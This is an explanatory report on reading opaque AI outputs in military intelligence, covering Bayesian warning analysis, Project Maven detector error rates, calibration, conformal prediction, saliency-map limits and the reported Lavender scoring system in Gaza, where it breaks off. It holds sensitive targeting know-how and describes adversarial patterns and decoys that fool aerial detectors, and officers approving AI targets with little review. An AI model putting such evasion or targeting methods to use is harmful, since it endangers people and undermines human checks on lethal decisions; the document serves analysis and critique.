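# Interpreting AI-Derived Military Intelligence When Its Reasoning Cannot Be Fully Explained

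## Military signals, intentions and model outputs without reasons

Military intelligence is information about an adversary or a potential battlefield that specialists collect, check and interpret for a commander or government. Over the past decade, armed forces have handed part of this work to AI models. Some models find vehicles, ships and aircraft in satellite and drone images. Others flag departures from a normal pattern, score people or places, or draft written assessments. The user receives a box on a picture, a number or a paragraph, and often nobody can explain how the model produced it. An output is opaque when the user cannot reconstruct how it was derived.

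Anyone who receives a model output without reasons has to separate three questions. The first is whether the detection is correct, such as whether there really are forty tanks in a field. The second is what the tanks' presence means, since their owner could be preparing to attack, training or making a threat. The third is what would justify acting on the output, whether by warning a president or launching a missile. A model with an excellent record of detecting tanks can still be useless for judging whether their owner is about to attack.

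### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a satellite photographs forty tanks parked in rows near a border because somebody chose that patch of ground. Each image covers little ground. In Defense Daily's *Images from Space for Maven Depend on Analysis of Tiny Field*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, which produces intelligence from imagery and maps), called the fields of view "tiny". The photograph adds a place and a time to what people already suspected. It doesn't show the ground beyond the frame, what happens between satellite passes or anything under cloud or netting. Many images are also discarded before an analyst sees them. Companies deliver 50,000 commercial images a week as raw files, and NGA's analysts use 10,000, according to Defense Daily's *10,000 "Operationally Relevant" Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA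 Per Week*.

In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth described how people label the objects in a large body of data, engineers build a model from it, and the model then detects objects in new data. For the tank park, the output might be forty boxes, each with the class "tank", a position and a score. This is useful because software can count the boxes, compare them with last week's and search a whole province for more. In *National Security Space Programs*, NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that military commands using NGA Maven, the agency's object-detection programme, reported finding objects of interest in as little as a fifth of the time it used to take.

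This step loses any object that isn't in the detector's list of classes. Washing lines between the tanks would show that the crews are living there, but the detector won't report them unless someone included washing lines as a class. Detectors also make mistakes about the tanks, at rates that vary with terrain and weather.

The analyst contributes things the detector lacks, such as a memory of past exercises, an intercepted radio call and a list of rival explanations. A good analyst also looks for corroboration, which is support from a source whose errors have different causes from those of the first. A second run of the same model on the same photograph does not count. But the model's output now influences where the analyst looks. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among the benefits of its tools, and analysts consequently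 spend less time on activity that the tools do not flag.

The observation is shorter still by the time it reaches a commander. Scolese (2026), director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites, says in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* that analysts need time to dig into metadata, trace data sources and investigate anomalies, while troops need fused information fast. An output therefore tends to lose the material needed to check it just before it reaches the person who will act on it. Sometimes that is fine. Scolese's example is the "Red Dot" programme, which combined intercepted signals with satellite imagery to mark the probable positions of roadside bombs. If a dot is wrong, a soldier who drives around it loses only a few minutes.

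Targeting can leave little time for each decision. According to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, and a cell of 20 people had matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people split a thousand decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

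Volume is the reason that few people propose to take the model out of this chain. NGA's present director, Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress that the data her agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Unless the workforce triples too, the share that a human being looks at must fall. Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day in 2025, and even two million would come to more than 130 a day for each of the agency's roughly 15,000 specialists. (Another figure for NGA, 70,000 data points a second, is not about imagery at all: Defense One's *Swamped with cybersecurity data, NGA hopes ChatGPT-like tools can help* (2023) makes clear that it counts events in the agency's cybersecurity centre.)

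### Where the reasons go missing

An output can be opaque for quite different reasons, and addressing one does not help with the others. People tend to call all of them a "black box" problem.

The best-known case is the inscrutable model. A neural network computes its score from millions or billions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason that a person could read. In May 2026, Scolese called explainability "a major concern" and "still an open area of research". He singled out data fusion, where software merges several kinds of measurement into one result. The answers are "not always immediately verifiable", and nature or the adversary has often obscured the measurements behind them. His remedy is testing, monitoring and documentation, which is sensible, but the resulting track record doesn't explain why the model drew a box around a particular tank.

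When a system's workings are withheld, by contrast, somebody does understand them. A company may be protecting its design as a trade secret, or a security officer may have restricted the source. Even a simple rule is opaque to a user who lacks permission to read it. The user needs access, or a trusted inspector who has it, rather than research on neural networks.

Information can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from, when it was collected and what was done to it afterwards. Suppose staff copy a building's coordinates and label from one database to another but leave out the date. A user could then understand every step of the model that reads the final database and still not know whether the label is two weeks or ten years old. Only record-keeping at the time of collection prevents this, and studying the model later will not recover the date.

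In May 2025, Whitworth announced the first two models accredited by NGA, along with criteria for a "model card", a standard sheet that describes a model and its limits. The card helps with inscrutable models and, if the developer fills it in honestly, with models whose workings are withheld, but it doesn't help with a missing date.

### Signals, noise and what an adversary can fake

Suppose the model has correctly detected forty tanks in the field, its reasoning is open to inspection, and every date is known. The second question would still be almost as hard to answer.

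The standard account of why warnings are missed comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, who studied the American failure to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941. In the sense she made familiar, a signal is an observation that bears on the question an analyst is trying to answer, and noise is everything else. In *Pearl Harbor*, she found that the signals were scattered across several government agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept others from being shared. Complaints about withheld workings are therefore much older than AI. Other signals were lost among observations that pointed elsewhere, towards a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. Noise of this sort is good evidence for some other conclusion, and it looks like noise only to a reader who knows what happened.

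The book's foreword attributes the danger more to "a poverty of expectations" than to a lack of skill at reading signs. This applies directly to object detectors, because their list of classes reflects what people expected before the crisis, when they were thinking about an earlier one.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew another distinction, between signals and indices. His signals are statements or acts whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or the announcement of an exercise. A lying government can issue the same note about as easily as an honest one. Indices are statements or acts that observers believe are hard to fake because they are so closely tied to what a state can or will do. To avoid confusion, this section calls Jervis's signals "messages" and keeps "signal" for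 Wohlstetter's broader sense.

An index can lose its value as evidence once an adversary learns that its opponent relies on it, because the adversary then has a motive to fake or suppress it. In an interview with The Cipher Brief about geospatial intelligence, an interviewee named Currie said that people change their behaviour when they learn that someone has understood it, and that the analysts then "have to start all over again". Opacity makes this problem worse, because an analyst who cannot reconstruct which features led a model to flag a site also cannot judge how easily an adversary could fake them. The flag might be based on deep tracks left by heavy vehicles, or on outlines that painted plywood would reproduce.

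Even real tanks are mainly evidence of an adversary's capability, or what it is able to do, rather than its intention, or what it has decided or is inclined to do. An army takes weeks to assemble, but intentions can change overnight, and sometimes there is no intention yet for any sensor to detect. A leader may mass troops to see what concessions they bring and decide whether to attack only in the final week. During the Russian build-up around Ukraine in 2022, people who agreed about what forces were present still disagreed about whether Russia would invade.

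Warning analysts try to infer an adversary's intentions from indicators, observable events that they choose in advance as signs that the adversary is preparing some course of action. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, counts accurate warning among the most important and most misunderstood functions of intelligence. Whitworth thought it a larger job than finding targets, "because it's so global", according to Defense Daily's *NGA Director Outlines AI Effort For Warning Indicators*. Defense One quoted Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying in 2023 that generative AI "can't determine intent", though he allowed that it could help an analyst towards a guess. He was speaking of the tools of 2023, which have changed a great deal since. But part of the difficulty lies in the evidence, and a better tool would not remove it, as some simple arithmetic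 shows.

### How much forty tanks should change a mind

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which an observation should shift a belief. Its handiest form uses odds. Let I stand for invasion, E for exercise and D for the observation:

$$\frac{P(I\mid D)}{P(E\mid D)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(E)}\times\frac{P(D\mid I)}{P(D\mid E)}$$

The left side is the odds after the observation. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which should start from the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among all comparable cases. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

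In an invented case, one in five build-ups of this kind has ended in invasion and the rest were exercises. The prior probability of invasion is therefore 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Massed armour is almost certain before an invasion (probability 0.95) and nearly as likely in a large exercise, which also needs tanks (0.90). The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.06, or about 0.26, which raises the probability of invasion from 20% to about 21%.

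The detector's accuracy does not affect that result, because the figures 0.95 and 0.90 describe armour that is really there. The commander's estimate would still be 21% if the model were flawless and every detection came with a full explanation.

If a hundred more detections of the same tanks arrive that afternoon, they should barely change the probability of invasion. Given that the tanks are in the field, the next pass will find them with practically the same probability whether their crews are preparing for war or for manoeuvres, so each further likelihood ratio is practically 1. Multiplying by 1.06 again for each detection would be valid only if the detections were independent of one another given the hypothesis. It would raise the probability of invasion to about 98% (using the unrounded ratio), even though analysts had learned only that the tanks were still parked. The repeated detections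 do help establish that the tanks exist, but less than their number suggests, because a model that mistakes a decoy for a tank once will probably keep doing so.

Silence can be stronger evidence than many detections. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied Bayesian reasoning to Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. The absence of a signal is evidence when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. A system that reports only detections leaves this evidence out.

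*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* also separates belief from action. Its analyst must choose between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more, and a low probability may still justify an alert if the consequences are grave enough. In the invented case, suppose that a needless alert does one unit of harm and a timely one prevents more than that. At a probability of 21%, alerting is the better choice if a timely alert prevents more than about 3.8 units. A government might reasonably move its aircraft out of range on such odds, but it would need a much stronger case to bomb the tanks.

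### The transparent battlefield

Many soldiers think this view is too pessimistic. They argue that sensors are now so numerous and cheap that armies can no longer hide what they are doing. The intelligence staff of the US Army's training command, T2COM G2 (2024), lists an "increasingly transparent battlefield" among twelve conditions it expects in large wars. It attributes this to phones and other widely available devices, which let many more participants gather, process and share information that only rich states could once collect. Expensive sensors are multiplying too. Scolese said that the NRO had added more than 200 satellites in two years, and that this made hostile activity much harder to hide.

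The argument that imagery can reveal intentions rests on persistent observation, because a series of images shows a process that a single photograph cannot. *Глава Национального агентства геопространственной разведки США заявила, что «эпоха карт и разрешения* (2026), published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, gives the example of an American carrier group leaving San Diego. Ten years ago, the group could cross much of the Pacific between Chinese observations. Analysts now estimate that Chinese satellites can follow US surface ships continuously from port to their area of operations, which yields their course, speed and time of arrival. The article argues that a well-calibrated series of images exposes a build-up long before the event is obvious. It adds that if the camera angle, light or calibration drifts from one orbit to the next, a model cannot distinguish a change on the ground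 from an artefact of the image.

Bayes's rule supports much of this argument. Persistent surveillance adds much more evidence when it yields a different observation than when it repeats an earlier one. Suppose the adversary has announced that its exercise ends on Friday, and the tanks are still in the field a week later. If the probability of that is 0.9 before an invasion and 0.2 after a genuine exercise, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the probability of invasion rises from 21% to about 54%. The images may be nearly identical to those from the week before, but they are new evidence because the announced end date has passed. An adversary who wants to disguise an invasion as an exercise must also now maintain the disguise in its fuel, ammunition and medical stores every day, in view of everyone. Jervis's indices are therefore harder to fake, because the adversary cannot tell which hours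 will go unwatched.

Critics dispute both the extent of transparency and the inference from seeing to understanding. Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024), writing for the French research institute Ifri, argue that transparency varies so much between domains of warfare that they would prefer to speak of "transparencies" in the plural. American officials have also been lowering expectations. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, Markham complained in May 2026 of people who want to know "everything about everything all the time". Bill Adkins, the NRO's second-in-command, described its capability as considerable but "not infinite" (NRO, 2026). *The Illusion of Transparency* argues that raw data are not yet intelligence and that the adversary's intent remains difficult to determine however many sensors are watching.

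Bluffing is probably the harder problem for the optimists. The worked example had only two hypotheses, but a real analyst must consider at least one more, that the adversary is threatening an invasion it does not mean to carry out. A government that wants to win concessions with a threat needs observers to believe the threat, so it too will pay for fuel and field hospitals. Costly preparations therefore distinguish an exercise from a crisis quite well, but their likelihood ratio between a bluff and a war may be close to 1. The analyst has to find a preparation that a bluffer would not pay for, which may not appear until the last few days.

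## Project Maven's image detectors and their error rates

Before analysts can judge whether the forty tanks are a bluff or the start of a war, somebody has to establish that they are tanks. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has attempted this kind of detection since 2017. Much about it is secret, but officials and journalists have released enough about its mistakes to show what an analyst can and can't learn from an accuracy figure.

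### From pixels to a scored box

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an object detector is a long chain of arithmetic that turns the grid into a list of boxes. In a typical design, each layer of the chain multiplies small patches of numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Early layers give large values where there is an edge or a corner. Later ones give large values for bigger arrangements, such as a long rectangle with a shorter one on top. The last layer produces a few numbers for each of thousands of candidate positions: four that fix the corners of a box, and one raw number *z* for each class on the detector's list. The software then squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

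$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The software converts a raw number of 1.6 for "tank" into a score of 0.83. When several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest so that one tank isn't counted many times.

A detector learns to recognize tanks from labelled images rather than from a written description. A training program compares the detector's boxes with the human labels and adjusts millions of weights to shrink the difference. The final weights are the ones that performed well on the labelled images, so if most of the tanks in those images stood on sand, sand may raise the detector's score for a tank.

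A score therefore doesn't show what the detector based it on. The same 0.83 could come mostly from the gun barrel, from churned mud behind the vehicle or from a shadow at the usual angle. The formula also doesn't ensure that 83 out of every 100 boxes with that score are correct, so somebody has to check this before treating the score as a probability.

The user normally sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. A tank that scores between 0.5 and 0.9 appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. A lower threshold finds more real tanks but also produces more false detections. The right threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm, so a search for hidden missiles needs a different one from a list of bombing targets. An analyst who doesn't know the threshold can't judge whether an empty screen is good evidence that nothing is there.

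### From a white dot to the Maven Smart System

Most of what the public knows about Maven's early performance comes from a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, recounts how Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to go through drone video that people had no time to watch. For $120,000, a startup trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017. By the end of the year, the team had detectors running in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them.

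Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the detector treated every frame of video as a separate picture, so it would find a vehicle in one frame and lose it in the next, and the marking flickered on and off. It also flagged everything. Maven then sent someone who understood the screeners' work to sit with them and tune the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to shift during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus said more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

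Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a much more favorable figure from the time. A week into combat trials, the algorithm reportedly identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. "Accuracy" could mean recall (the share of real objects the detector finds), precision (the share of its detections that are correct) or some other measure. The two figures may describe different sites, but they could also both be true of the same detector on the same day, because a detector can find 80% of the vehicles present while most of the boxes it draws contain no vehicle.

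Cukor also wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a detection and get its coordinates. Google was supposed to build it, but declined to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, built what became the Maven Smart System. That system is easily confused with NGA Maven, NGA's name for the Maven imagery work it took over in January 2023. NGA Maven supplies detections, and the Maven Smart System is the software soldiers use to view them along with much other information, so a test of one does not measure the performance of the other.

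The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven for targeting in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test one evening that summer at a base in North Carolina, in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This was an easy test because the target was a real tank near an American base.

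Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in February 2022 the detectors were not suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight, and used images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv as training data. The detectors began to find things, and by May the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, with 267 on the busiest day. That figure counts all the tips the Americans sent, including an unknown share that were wrong.

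Maven has since spread to every American combatant command, and NATO bought its own version of the Smart System in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer on new uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026), and American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, where language models sped up the work around the detections.

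### The 60% figure and what came after it

The accuracy figures still quoted for Maven date from Bloomberg's reporting of February 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data was weighted towards desert scenes, and the system was less accurate elsewhere. Bloomberg put its accuracy below 30% in bad conditions such as snow.

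"Correctly identified" seems to mean recall, in which case these figures don't count false positives, such as haystacks labeled as tanks. Trained people also got about one object in six wrong. If people and software had made their mistakes independently, both would have missed only about 6% of the objects (0.16 × 0.40), but in practice they probably struggle with many of the same half-hidden vehicles.

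Most of the figures published since then are about speed. Whitworth said in 2025 that the delay in running NGA's models had improved by 80% in a year. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) repeats public reports that processing satellite imagery for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. On accuracy, NGA lists models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among Maven's achievements, but gives no test results. Shelby Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis who now argues for much faster adoption, also writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) of models that outperform human-only workflows, but gives no figures.

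Manson's reporting is less favorable. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones meant for a war in the Pacific, and told Hendrix that sea spray on a lens could make an algorithm lose the ship it was tracking. But detecting objects with a small camera on a drone boat is different from detecting them in satellite images, and image models have improved a great deal since early 2024. It would be a mistake to quote 60% as Maven's accuracy today, or to assume that NGA's claim holds in snow.

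### Twenty launchers in ten thousand tiles

Even an excellent detector can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose analysts divide a province into 10,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a mobile missile launcher. The detector has a recall of 90%, well above Maven's reported 60%, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the tiles without a launcher.

It finds 20 × 0.90 = 18 of the launchers. It also flags 9,980 × 0.01, or about 100, of the other tiles. Its precision is therefore

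$$\frac{18}{18+99.8}\approx 0.15$$

One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In this province, an officer with that habit would approve five or six false flags for each launcher.

The detector's precision is low in the province because the base rate of launchers there is low. If half the tiles contained launchers, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 99%. A vendor who tests on a collection full of launchers can therefore report a high precision that does not predict the detector's precision in the province. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better from the test to the field, although they also change with the terrain.

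Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more launchers. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001 and the recall to 0.70, the detector would flag 14 launchers and about 10 other tiles. Precision would rise to 58%, but the detector would miss six launchers instead of two.

A better way is to look again with something else. Suppose that a radar satellite covers the flagged tiles, and a second detector working on its images has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. It is worse than the first on both counts. But if its errors have different causes, its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a tile that both detectors flag has odds of

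$$\frac{18}{99.8}\times\frac{0.80}{0.05}\approx 2.9$$

which is a probability of about 74%. In numbers of tiles, about 14 launchers and 5 false flags survive the second look. The radar detector fails to confirm the other four launchers, so its silence doesn't clear a tile. A tile that only the first detector flagged still has a 4% chance of holding a launcher, some eighteen times the rate for the province.

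The gain from a second sensor depends on the two sensors making independent errors, and an adversary can use decoys to make both err together. A painted plywood launcher may pass for real on camera, but radar responds to metal and shape and will usually show the difference. A decoy with a metal skin may pass for real on both. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false flags are metal-skinned decoys, and that the radar detector flags them as often as it flags real launchers. Its false-alarm rate of 0.05, which was measured on ordinary fields and lorries, then applies only to the other 20. The second look leaves 14 launchers, 64 decoys and about one other false flag, so precision rises only from 15% to 18%.

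Software that merges data from several sensors can hide this problem. Matei and Reed describe a Maven technology, Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting, whose algorithms fuse such data into one prioritised assessment. That assessment may well be more accurate than one from any single sensor, but an analyst who sees only the merged result can't tell whether both the radar and the camera supported it or only the camera did. Telling an enemy from a bystander takes still more evidence, and Defense One (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying of that task, "You need to have layers."

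*Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) warns that AI systems can now produce synthetic satellite images of deployments that never happened. These images cost less to make than physical decoys such as plywood launchers. A detector may identify tanks in a fake image with high scores, and in a sense it would be right, because the image does show tanks. No test of the detector will reveal that the image is fake. The analyst needs to know where the image came from, or to get a new one from a satellite that the adversary can't reach. Krohley worries most about material from the open internet and wants trained people on the ground to check it. That is good advice where people can get to the site, but they can seldom get to an enemy's missile fields.

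### Testing a detector without opening it

A user who can't interpret a model's weights can still measure its error rate by running it on images whose contents somebody has verified. These images must have played no part in training. If testers pick tiles at random from one satellite pass, half of a tank park may end up in the training set and the other half in the test set, which would make the measured error rate misleadingly low. Testers can make the test fairer by withholding entire regions, seasons or a sensor from training and reporting the results for each separately.

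An image model can be much less accurate on newer images, or in particular regions, than its test results suggest. For *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to identify how land and buildings were used in satellite images taken before 2013. It was right about 60% of the time on held-out images from the same years. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy fell to 53% overall and to 32% in Africa, its worst region. The model was a classifier rather than a military detector, but its overall accuracy would have misled anyone working on Africa, much as a detector's could.

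Separate results require many verified images, and few exist for rare weapons. A detector that finds 18 of 20 launchers in a test has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Images without launchers matter just as much. If testers try 300 of them and get no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which in the province above meant a hundred false flags. Pierson says that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones in training data too, and that models for targeting need validation across sensors, conditions and time. An analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, but a targeting officer may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and adversaries keep altering both tanks.

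Test results also go out of date. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The process should work this way, but old test results don't automatically apply to a retrained model. Overnight retraining, as in Ukraine, leaves little time for new tests. Pierson wants the Pentagon to approve models on the understanding that they will keep learning, with retraining and monitoring written into the approval. NGA has invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker. The two approaches are compatible only if someone reruns the tests after every update.

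The next check is calibration, which is whether the model's scores match how often it is right. Testers group the model's boxes by score, work out what share of each group is correct, and plot that share against the score. If only 60% of the boxes scored near 0.83 are correct, the curve falls below the diagonal there, which means the model is overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found overconfidence in many image classifiers and removed most of it by dividing the models' raw outputs by a single constant chosen on held-out data. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) showed that simple corrections of this sort, made after training, worked better for object detectors than more elaborate methods built into training.

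A confidence score is calibrated for a particular mix of images. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the tiles hold launchers, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In the province, only 20 of 10,000 tiles hold launchers, so the starting odds are 20 to 9,980. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives a probability of about 0.8%, though the screen would still show 0.80. Pierson writes that American forces have only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores. A sensible first rule would be to state the base rate behind each score.

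### Images unlike the training data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration on ordinary test images was a poor guide to calibration on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered ones. An alarm for unfamiliar images would therefore help. The usual method compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images and raises a warning if they are far apart. Another method raises a warning when the network's top score is unusually low.

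*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that methods for flagging unfamiliar images measure whether a model is uncertain or whether its internal features look unusual, and that neither is the same as the image being of a new kind. A model trained to tell tanks from lorries may register only that a new type of crane is long, boxy and tracked, and confidently label it a tank, in which case neither measure would flag it. A good fake will also pass, because it is made to resemble real imagery. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe et al., 2025) recommends that analysts learn the limits of the training data so that they can anticipate errors. An analyst who knew in February 2022 that the detectors had been trained on few images of snow could expect mistakes in snowy scenes without an automated warning.

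Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, takes a different approach and has a mathematical guarantee. In place of one label, the user gets a set of labels. The procedure for a vehicle classifier runs as follows. Testers set aside *n* verified images. For each, they record how wrong the model was, for instance 1 minus the score it gave to the true label. They choose a tolerated error rate α and take as their cutoff *q* the recorded value at position ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉, counting up from the smallest. With 99 images and α = 0.10, that is the 90th. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is at least 1 − *q*. Then

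$$P(\text{true label is in the set})\ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds however bad the model is, though a poor model yields large sets. An analyst who gets "T-72 or T-90" learns that the image isn't enough to tell the two tanks apart, which a bare "T-72, 0.61" would not have made clear.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new image and the verified images were equally likely to arrive in any order. War breaks this assumption because seasons change and the enemy moves, repaints and hides its vehicles to avoid detection. The guarantee is also an average, so 90% overall can mean 95% in the desert and 70% in snow, if four in five images come from the desert. For rare objects, the average can be worthless. A procedure that answered "no launcher" for all 10,000 tiles would be correct 99.8% of the time and miss every launcher. Calibrating on launchers separately fixes this,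 but a useful 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 verified launcher images.

Researchers have been extending the method to detectors, which must correctly determine whether an object is present, where it is and what class it belongs to. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol and colleagues (2025) first choose a score threshold that limits how many objects the detector misses on average, then enlarge the boxes and label sets to limit errors in position and class. Users can therefore set the threshold to meet a stated limit on the miss rate instead of guessing, but the guarantee still assumes that new images are exchangeable with those used for calibration.

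### Editing the image, and heat maps

The most direct way to learn what a detector relies on is to change the picture and run it again. An analyst can erase the muddy tracks behind a tank, cover its turret, or paste the tank onto snow. If the detector's score hardly changes when the tank is erased but collapses when the muddy tracks are, the detector was responding to the mud. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) found that detectors sometimes missed objects pasted into ordinary photographs, and sometimes changed their answers about other things elsewhere in the picture. However, a crude edit such as a grey rectangle over a turret is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score may be a reaction to the rectangle. Image generators can now help by filling the gap with plausible ground, though the fill may introduce errors of its own.

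Adversaries can run the same experiment if they get hold of a similar model. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du and colleagues designed printed patterns that, when laid on or around a car, sharply lowered the score a detector gave it from above, although a human analyst would still see a car with an odd pattern on it.

Vendors more often offer a heat map, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses calculus to measure how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on one of the network's later layers and marks broader regions. Either can expose a gross fault, such as a "ship" score that depends on the wake. But neither identifies which feature in the highlighted area affected the score. Highlighting over the back of a tank could reflect the engine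 deck, its shadow or the exhaust stain on the ground.

Some saliency maps reveal little about what a model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reports tests in which trained image networks had their learned weights replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. This destroyed the networks' ability to recognise anything, so a map that explained the network should have changed completely. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM kept producing much the same outlines until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Some of the maps also looked much the same when networks were trained on shuffled labels. The failing methods behaved rather like edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without using anything a model has learned. An analyst would find a map that highlighted a tank's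 outline very convincing, even if it didn't show why the network had detected a tank.

Later work found limits to the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising from the top leaves some information from the lower layers intact, so a map may rightly stay partly the same, and the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that several widely used methods considered rigorous can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a model behaves. The basic idea of the randomisation test has nevertheless held up well. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that splits a language model's internal numbers into supposedly meaningful features, and found that the standard measures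 of interpretability were similar for trained and random models. An analyst who receives a heat map with a detection can treat it as a suggestion about which pixels to edit before running the detector again.

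## Lavender in Gaza and acting on a score after a sample check

Analysts can usually check whether an object is a tank by getting a better photograph, but no photograph can show whether a man belongs to an armed group. This makes a model that scores people harder to test than one that finds vehicles. The best-known example of a model that scores people is Lavender, which Israeli intelligence analysts used in Gaza after Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the territory, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the officers who have spoken to journalists disagree about what Lavender is and how much people relied on it.

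### What the officers described

Most of what the public knows comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with its sister site Local Call and based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A data team had trained it on information about known operatives, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics. Anyone whose rating was high enough became a potential target.

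Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on where the military set the threshold. Nobody has published a count of how many of the marked people the IDF attacked. The officers' accounts of the strikes conflict. One said that "tens of thousands" of marked people were eventually entered into software that tracked when they came home. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two.

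About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of "several hundred" names by hand. They found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt its list without looking into the raw intelligence behind each name. (If E.'s dates are right, much of the mass bombing came before this approval.)

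The officers said that the only remaining check on a junior target's identity was whether the person was male, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. estimated that he spent 20 seconds on each name, long enough to listen to a voice, and checked dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he told the magazine. A separate review of the expected civilian deaths followed, and two officers put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

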